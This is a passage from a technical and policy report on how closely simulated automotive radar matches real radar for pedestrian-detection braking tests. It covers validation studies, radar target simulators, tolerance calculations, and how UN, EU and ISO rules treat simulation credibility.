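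| Tracker, in detail | Position errors in two directions; number of objects | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Detections, overall | Point-cloud distance; Wasserstein distance | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Detections, in detail | Number of points; range, angle and velocity separately | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average | | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The tracker's box from the ideal model's data had an overlap of 0.545 with its box from real data, against about 0.35 for the ray-casting and data-driven models. Box overlap was the only one of the five tracker measures on which the ideal model came first. Its point cloud was the furthest from the real one, with a scaled distance of 0.381, compared with 0.152 for ray casting and 0.051 for the data-driven model. The ideal model places its points evenly around the car's outline, which makes the box easy to estimate. The tracker also did well with the real data, because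 the developers had tuned it on real radar.

The ray-casting model had the smallest overall gap between simulated and real radar in almost all of the eight scenario types. The exception was crossing traffic, where the data-driven model did best and the ray-casting and ideal models did relatively poorly. Crossing is the most common manoeuvre in pedestrian tests, so a model's good average over other manoeuvres is weak evidence that it suits those tests. The gaps were larger with several vehicles than with one, probably because the models leave out effects such as multipath reflections.

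### Who decides the weights?

The overall score gives all four levels the same weight. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that some uses may need a realistic tracking result more than a realistic point cloud, or the reverse. Applying other weights to their figures changes which model is best:

| Weight of the tracker's results | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray casting |
|---|---|---|---|
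| 0% | 0.34 | **0.12** | 0.16 |
| 50%, as in the study | 0.32 | **0.23** | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.29 | **0.28** |
| 100% | **0.30** | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Each of the three models gets the best overall score under some choice of weights, so people can't use that score to choose a model until they have decided what the simulation is for. Other teams use different weights. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) describes a lidar competition in which accurate detection on real scans counts for 0.6 of the score and the realism of the simulated data for 0.4.

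Averaging over time can also hide brief but important errors, as Ngo and colleagues mention. If the simulated radar detects a pedestrian half a second before the real one does, the average over a 30-second run hardly changes, but the difference can determine whether the car stops.

### Corner reflectors on a test site

NVIDIA tested a real radar on an open site in California, using two corner reflectors with known radar cross-sections (RCS) of 15.71 and 4.79 dBsm. It placed them at 1,211 positions in one half of the radar's field of view, measured the positions with a lidar and rebuilt the scene in DRIVE Sim. The errors in distance, angle and RCS had means and standard deviations of the same order of magnitude for the real and simulated radar. This is a loose criterion, because two values of the same order can still differ several-fold.

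The second experiment tested whether the radar can separate two objects. NVIDIA compared 15 arrangements, with the reflectors either in the same place or a short distance apart, and counted how often the real and simulated radars each returned the expected number of detections. An arrangement passed if the two rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. Eleven arrangements passed, one failed with a difference of exactly 20 points, and three failed with differences of 40, 95 and 95 points.

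In all four cases that don't pass, the simulated radar reported two objects more often than the real radar did. For example, with one reflector half a metre behind the other at 50 m, the real radar's long-range scan always returned a single detection, while the simulated radar did so in only 5% of scans. NVIDIA attributes the differences to gaps in the data sheet and to its own estimate of the supplier's detection threshold, and considers the result close enough. It may not be close enough for a test with a pedestrian next to a parked car, because a simulated radar that separates objects too well makes a false pass more likely.

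In the third experiment, a car drove towards a corner reflector at 10, 40 and 80 km/h. The simulated and measured velocities agreed well, including the wrong values that a radar reports when an object moves too fast for its measuring range. NVIDIA left vehicles and pedestrians to later experiments. A corner reflector is easy to simulate because it is rigid and has a single strong echo that changes little when it turns slightly.

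### A car on a motorway

Magosi and colleagues evaluated one manoeuvre from their motorway drives. Two cars started one behind the other at 30 km/h, and the front car then pulled away until it was 250 m ahead. The real radar was a Continental ARS308, and the simulated one was CarMaker's ray-tracing radar, with its settings taken from the data sheet and its materials left at their defaults.

The team made histograms of the detections' positions and velocities relative to the target car's true values, and compared them using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For a real histogram $P$, a simulated histogram $Q$ and their average $A = (P+Q)/2$, it is

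$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{A_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{A_i}}$$

The result is 0% if the histograms are identical and 100% if they don't overlap.

| Quantity | Short-range scan, up to 60 m | Long-range scan, up to 60 m | Long-range scan, 60 to 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 54.8% | 46.5% | 44.1% |
| Position across the road | 53.1% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
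| Velocity | 51.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

These values look bad, but it's hard to tell how bad. If the real detections fall equally into two neighbouring histogram bins and all the simulated ones fall into one of them, the distance is already 56%, even when the bins are only a few centimetres wide. Two histograms that don't overlap have a distance of 100% whether they are 10 cm or 10 m apart. The Wasserstein distance would distinguish these cases.

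The team didn't tune the model and used only one type of target car, so the figures don't show how good the simulated radar could be. They had to add the sensor's range error to the simulated data afterwards because the software had no setting for it. The paper's stated focus is the rapid fluctuation of the radar cross-section, but the published distances cover only position and velocity.

### Training on simulated radar, testing on real radar

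Another kind of indirect comparison is to train a neural network on simulated data and test whether this improves its performance on real data. Mishra and colleagues, who first published their results in November 2025, did this with C-Shenron. They first trained their network to match simulated radar frames with written descriptions of the traffic. They then trained it on 20,753 labelled real frames from the RADIATE dataset and tested it on 8,614 others. They scored it by average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections and is 100 for a perfect detector.

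| Training before the real frames | Score with all real labels | Score with 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated radar | 42.7 | 22.6 |
| Simulated radar, standard method | 46.6 | 24.8 |
| Simulated radar, method that takes similarity between scenes into account | 52.5 | 29.9 |

The simulated data evidently have something in common with real radar data, even though the real sensor was of a different type. But the experiment is weak evidence of fidelity, because training on real frames can correct errors the network learned from the simulated data, and a braking test in a simulator includes no such correction. The result also depends heavily on something other than the radar model, since the better training method added more to the score (5.9 points) than the simulated data did with the standard method (3.9 points). In addition, all labelled objects were vehicles.

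### Comparisons that include people

Of the recent validations, *4D-RaDiff* is the most relevant to the pedestrian problem, because it uses recordings from the streets of Delft and reports pedestrians separately. It compares a learned model with a simpler method that draws each point's RCS from the statistics of the object's class. For pedestrians, the simpler method's RCS values were about twice as far from the real ones as the learned model's (8.99 against 4.52 on the paper's distance measure). The learned model hardly improved the Doppler velocities (0.85 against 0.86). Object catalogues that store one value per class are cruder than either method.

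The indirect comparison was less encouraging. A detector trained only on generated scenes scored 10 to 13 for real pedestrians, while one trained on real scenes scored 34.9. The generated people may not be the main cause. When the team added generated road users to real training scenes, the pedestrian score was 42.3, nearly the same as with copies of real ones (43.2). The generated background, or how people and background fit together, may matter more, although the detector could also learn from the real pedestrians already in those scenes.

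Researchers who use radar to recognise human movement have gone further in comparing simulated and real micro-Doppler. *4D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Micro-Doppler Differentiable Rendering* (2026) compares simulated and real radar data for 335 recorded sequences of people, and reports separate correlations for the average velocity, the spread of velocities and the whole spectrogram. *HybridSim* (2026) combines direct and indirect comparison. It trains a classifier on simulated echoes of eight activities and tests it on real measurements of the same person, because standard image-similarity measures often fail to reflect how the RCS changes. Most of a radar image is empty, so a simulation can match nearly every pixel and still represent the person inaccurately. *A Physics-Informed Digital Twin Framework for Calibrated Sim-to-Real FMCW Radar Occupancy Estimation* also tests on real recordings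 of people, after adjusting the simulated noise to match a ten-second recording of the empty corridor.

None of these studies measures the distance at which a moving car first detects a pedestrian. The closest is the 2024 comparison at Chalmers, which used dummies behind parked cars and speeds of up to 30 km/h.

### Does a real radar in the loop solve the problem?

A radar target simulator, or echo generator, replaces the simulated sensor with a real one. Antennas in front of the radar receive its signal, and electronics send it back in a modified form that imitates an object. Gadringer, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Radar target stimulation for automotive applications*, give the three modifications for an object at distance $R$ with relative velocity $v$:

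$$\tau = \frac{2R}{c}, \qquad f_D = \frac{2 v f_0}{c}, \qquad G \propto \frac{RCS}{R^4}$$

A radar target simulator imitates a target's distance with a delay, its velocity with a Doppler shift and the strength of its echo with a gain. According to *A Four-Branch Radar Target Simulator with Fractional Delay on a PlutoSDR* (2026), current commercial instruments from Rohde & Schwarz and Keysight control all three. For a pedestrian ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the shift is about 7.1 kHz. The delay and the shift follow from the scenario, but the radar cross-section (RCS) doesn't, so someone has to assign it. If an engineer enters 10 dBsm for a pedestrian, the simulated echo is as strong as a car's.

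The method uses the manufacturer's real detection threshold and tracking software, so nobody has to guess them, and the radar can even stay behind its bumper. The test also reveals some mistakes in the artificial echo. If an echo doesn't weaken as the object moves away, the object appears to grow, and the radar's tracker may discard it. However, this check doesn't reveal a wrong RCS, because an echo that is 8 dB too strong at every distance still falls with the fourth power of the distance, as it should.

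Gadringer and colleagues calculated the radar cross section (RCS) by ray tracing through the simulated scene instead of taking it from a table. They had checked the calculation against theory for simple shapes such as a sphere, but had not yet compared it with measurements for arbitrary shapes. The hardware could play back only a few of the points that the ray tracing produced. In their tests, the part of the system for distances of 2 to 30 m imitated two independent objects. That is enough to represent a pedestrian and a parked car as one point each, but not the separate arms and legs of a walking person.

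### Setting an acceptable gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the 235 studies in their review report some kind of measurement or validation. They recommend judging this evidence against the specific claim the simulation is meant to support. In a braking test, the claim is that the real car would stop, so a team can work backwards from that claim to the largest error it can accept.

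The car in the earlier braking example needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h. If the simulated radar first detects the pedestrian at 35 m, the real radar could detect the pedestrian as close as 19 m and the verdict would still be right, so the real echo could be up to 10.6 dB weaker than the simulated one. At 70 km/h the car needs 33.4 m to stop, and the tolerance shrinks to 0.8 dB.

The team then has to check whether the gap can be measured that accurately. The known uncertainties fit within a tolerance of 10.6 dB but not within one of 0.8 dB. Individual body parts of the Karlsruhe dummy differed from the volunteer's by up to 2 dB, and one of the production radars in the NHTSA study needed corrections at least 2 dB apart for two reflectors of known RCS. No comparison with a mannequin could therefore show that the simulation is good enough at 70 km/h, so the team would have to run that test on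 a track.

Researchers can judge the distance between simulated and real point clouds against the distances between real recordings. Radar detections vary from run to run, so even two recordings of the same scenario differ. Ten recordings, for example, give 45 pairs to compare. If the simulated run is no further from the recordings than they are from each other, it is as close as another real drive would be. This test works only if the recordings vary less than the tolerance allows, because otherwise a poor model would also pass.

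Setting a separate limit for each quantity that affects the verdict is safer than setting one for an overall score. For braking, these quantities include the distance of the first detection, the longest gap between detections, and the number of missed objects. A single score would let an accurate velocity make up for a late detection, which it can't do on the road. This check should use recordings that the developers didn't use to tune the model, and the limits hold only for conditions similar to those in the recordings.

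## What do standards and regulators require of simulated tests?

The main international rules on automated driving don't set a maximum gap between simulated and real radar. The manufacturer decides how large a gap is acceptable and has to justify the choice to an assessor. The rules apply only to automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under certain conditions, so they don't cover a system like SMIRK, which only brakes in an emergency while a person drives.

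### Who has to show what to whom

In June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It approved two texts, one for each of two treaties, and they differ in legal effect.

UN Regulation No. 185 uses type approval, in which a government authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members notice that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

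Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law and binds no manufacturer directly. Each member country is expected to start adopting all or part of such a text, and must give its reasons in writing if it can't (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules, which by law must be specific and objective (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

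Both regulations centre on a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that the SMIRK team wrote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the forum's minutes, in which a co-chair of the drafting group says the texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale. The draft global regulation that Sidley analysed sets qualitative performance requirements, such as that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to its driving. It sets no numerical limits for this and doesn't require any particular technology. Simulation has to be credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if it has doubts.

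To show that a simulation is credible under the draft, manufacturers mostly have to document it. London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, lists what the draft requires in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*: the scope and limits of the simulation tools, their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no required level of fidelity, but the quality of the simulation has to be proportionate to the risk. London's conclusion that simulation is now mandatory is premature, since one regulation isn't in force and the other needs national laws. rFpro also has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The list is plausible, though, because a proposed amendment from two weeks before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a paragraph requiring manufacturers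 to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

The European Commission also proposed guidance that would let assessors use simulation for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims, if the tests stay within the scope and capability of the tools (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, a simulated child with the wrong radar signature would distort both the original evidence and the check.

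### The EU's rules on simulation

The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The original version on EUR-Lex has a part on the credibility of simulation. It lists radar, lidar and camera models among the components that a manufacturer can validate, alongside models of the vehicle and of the environment, such as the road network, the weather and the interaction between road users.

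Neither list includes how strongly a pedestrian reflects radar. A manufacturer could validate the radar model with corner reflectors and the environment model with a road map without examining the child model in the object catalogue. Validating the radar and environment models together would be more likely to reveal an error in how the child model reflects radar. The regulation lists this as one of four options but requires only "one or more" of them. A manufacturer can therefore validate only the complete chain, an indirect comparison that can miss errors in the radar data.

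The suggested measures, which include the detection rate, the time to collision (TTC) and the moment braking starts, suit braking tests well. A wrong signature might not change any of them at close range, so the choice of validation scenarios matters as much as the choice of measures. The manufacturer also sets the threshold for agreement with reality and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

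Approval requires physical tests as well as any simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of these tests, where they apply to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. They include a stationary pedestrian target, a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in a car park. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

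These tests use a real radar and real targets, but cover only a few combinations of speed, position and weather. For all other conditions, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety in another way, often by simulation. The regulation requires a physical dummy on the track to have the characteristics that matter to the sensors, but its part on simulation states no equivalent requirement for the simulated objects in a catalogue.

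The regulation published on EUR-Lex requires assessors to have the necessary technical knowledge, including knowledge of two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. A radar that works exactly as designed but doesn't detect a small child at 40 m falls under ISO 21448. If the simulated child has an adult's echo, the test won't reveal this hazard. An assessor who knows the standard should therefore ask which weaknesses of the real sensor the simulation can reproduce. However, the regulation doesn't specifically require the radar expertise needed to judge a signature.

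### Rules for ordinary driver assistance

Most cars with automatic emergency braking still have a human driver, so they fall under other rules. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its text on EUR-Lex includes an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

Governments are still discussing how to allow simulation more widely in UN vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to start from the new text on automated driving rather than from UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists the issues they still had to settle, including uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills of auditors. Virtual tests would remain an alternative to physical ones. A future version of SMIRK for real cars could therefore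 face much the same questions about its simulator as a driverless taxi would.

### What ISO/PAS 34506 leaves out

On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which companies test automated driving systems. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification: the performance of the simulation environment, the process by which its developers built it, and the way people use it. For a radar test, these would roughly mean:

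- **Performance:** does the simulated car behave like the real one in the same scenario?
- **Process:** how did the developers build the simulator, test it and control changes?
- **Use:** does the team run only the kinds of tests for which the simulator is suitable?

The scheme gives manufacturers, test organisations and authorities a common method. According to Highways News, it can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. A manufacturer with a qualified simulator still has to make a safety case that the authority accepts.

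The scheme doesn't cover the validation of individual simulation models, of which ISO gives sensor models as an example. Qualification therefore doesn't show that anybody has validated the radar model, let alone the signature of one pedestrian. The assessor may still find a wrong signature when examining the whole environment, but only if a scenario depends on it. ISO's description of the draft also mentioned test benches with real hardware, where someone still has to enter the child's radar cross-section (RCS).

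Voluntary guidelines fill part of the gap. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes how to document one perception sensor model in a handbook so that others can judge its credibility within a particular simulator. Every other part of the simulation is supposed to have a similar handbook. A child's radar signature could belong in either the radar model's handbook or the object catalogue's, so each team might assume that the other has covered it.

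### The paperwork for one simulated child

Suppose a manufacturer wants EU approval for a driverless shuttle, and its evidence includes a simulated child who runs into the road. The manufacturer has to submit a "simulation handbook", which the authority may audit. The regulation doesn't mention radar signatures, but the table applies the handbook's general requirements, from the text on EUR-Lex, to the child's radar signature.

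| General requirement | What it would mean for the child |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Who measured the RCS, on how many children or mannequins, at what frequency and from which angles |
| Inputs from other companies | If the entry came with the simulator, why the manufacturer trusts it |
| Assumptions and limitations | For example, that the RCS is the same from every direction and the limbs don't move |
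| Version control | Which release of the catalogue and the radar model produced each result |
| Random models | How much the results vary between runs, and how to repeat a run exactly |
| Sensitivity analysis | How far the RCS can shift before the car no longer stops in time |
| Comparison with reality | Detection rate, TTC and start of braking in the same test with a child mannequin |
| Uncertainty | A range or distribution for the RCS, and its effect on the result |

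The sensitivity analysis would provide the experiment missing from the published research, at least for this one vehicle. But the regulation only requires manufacturers to identify the parameters that most influence the result. If the engineers vary the radar's noise and the road's grip but keep the child's RCS fixed, the analysis can't identify the RCS as one of those parameters.

The last row affects the claim because the regulation requires safety margins that depend on the uncertainty of the results. Suppose the simulated radar first detects the child at 40 m, and the manufacturer knows the child's RCS only to within 5 dB. If the real echo is 5 dB weaker, the real radar detects the child at 30 m. A car that starts braking half a second after detection and decelerates at 8 m/s² can stop within 40 m from 78 km/h, but within 30 m only from 66 km/h. The simulation would support a claim that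 the car stops in time from speeds up to 66 km/h, even though the simulated car does so from 78 km/h.

Manufacturers also have to try to separate uncertainty they can only estimate, such as the fluctuation of a moving child's echo, from uncertainty they can reduce. For example, measuring more children would reduce the uncertainty in the average RCS of children of a given size.

A careful manufacturer would produce something like this table, but a less careful one could describe the whole catalogue in a sentence or two, and the assessor would have to notice the missing detail. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on assessing the credibility of simulation tools under the EU regulation, which may help assessors ask better questions.

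### Should there be specific rules for radar?

The best argument against a fixed limit is that the acceptable error depends on the test. In the earlier braking example, the tolerance was 10.6 dB at 50 km/h but only 0.8 dB at 70 km/h. A legal limit of 3 dB would be needlessly strict at 50 km/h and far too loose at 70 km/h.

Specific rules could also tie manufacturers to one type of model. A rule requiring a table of RCS values by viewing angle would suit the MathWorks tools, but simulators that calculate echoes from a surface mesh have no such table, nor do most learned models. London adds that a simulation's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes different tools very hard to compare. He suspects that this is why the draft has no accuracy threshold. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supported the draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive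 rules in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA (2026)).

General rules work only if the assessor asks the right question, though, and a wrong radar signature is easy to overlook. Two manufacturers could gain approval with radar reflection values for the same simulated child that differ by 8 dB, and someone comparing their safety cases would notice only if both had stated their values. Radar reflection can be standardised, since ISO 19206-2 already does so for physical mannequins.

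More detailed rules may follow. In June 2026, China was drafting mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements for highly automated vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA calls the UN texts the beginning of a framework that will need further refinement (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). London also mentions a group at ASAM working on standard measures of simulation quality.

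The objections to a fixed limit don't apply to a duty to disclose. Regulators could require every safety case that relies on simulated radar to state where each pedestrian's signature came from and how many decibels it can be off before a verdict changes. This requirement would work for any type of model, because even a mesh-based simulator can output the strength of the echo it calculates. It would also cost little compared with the rest of a safety case. It would fit naturally in the draft guidance document for the two UN regulations. The forum could adopt that document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
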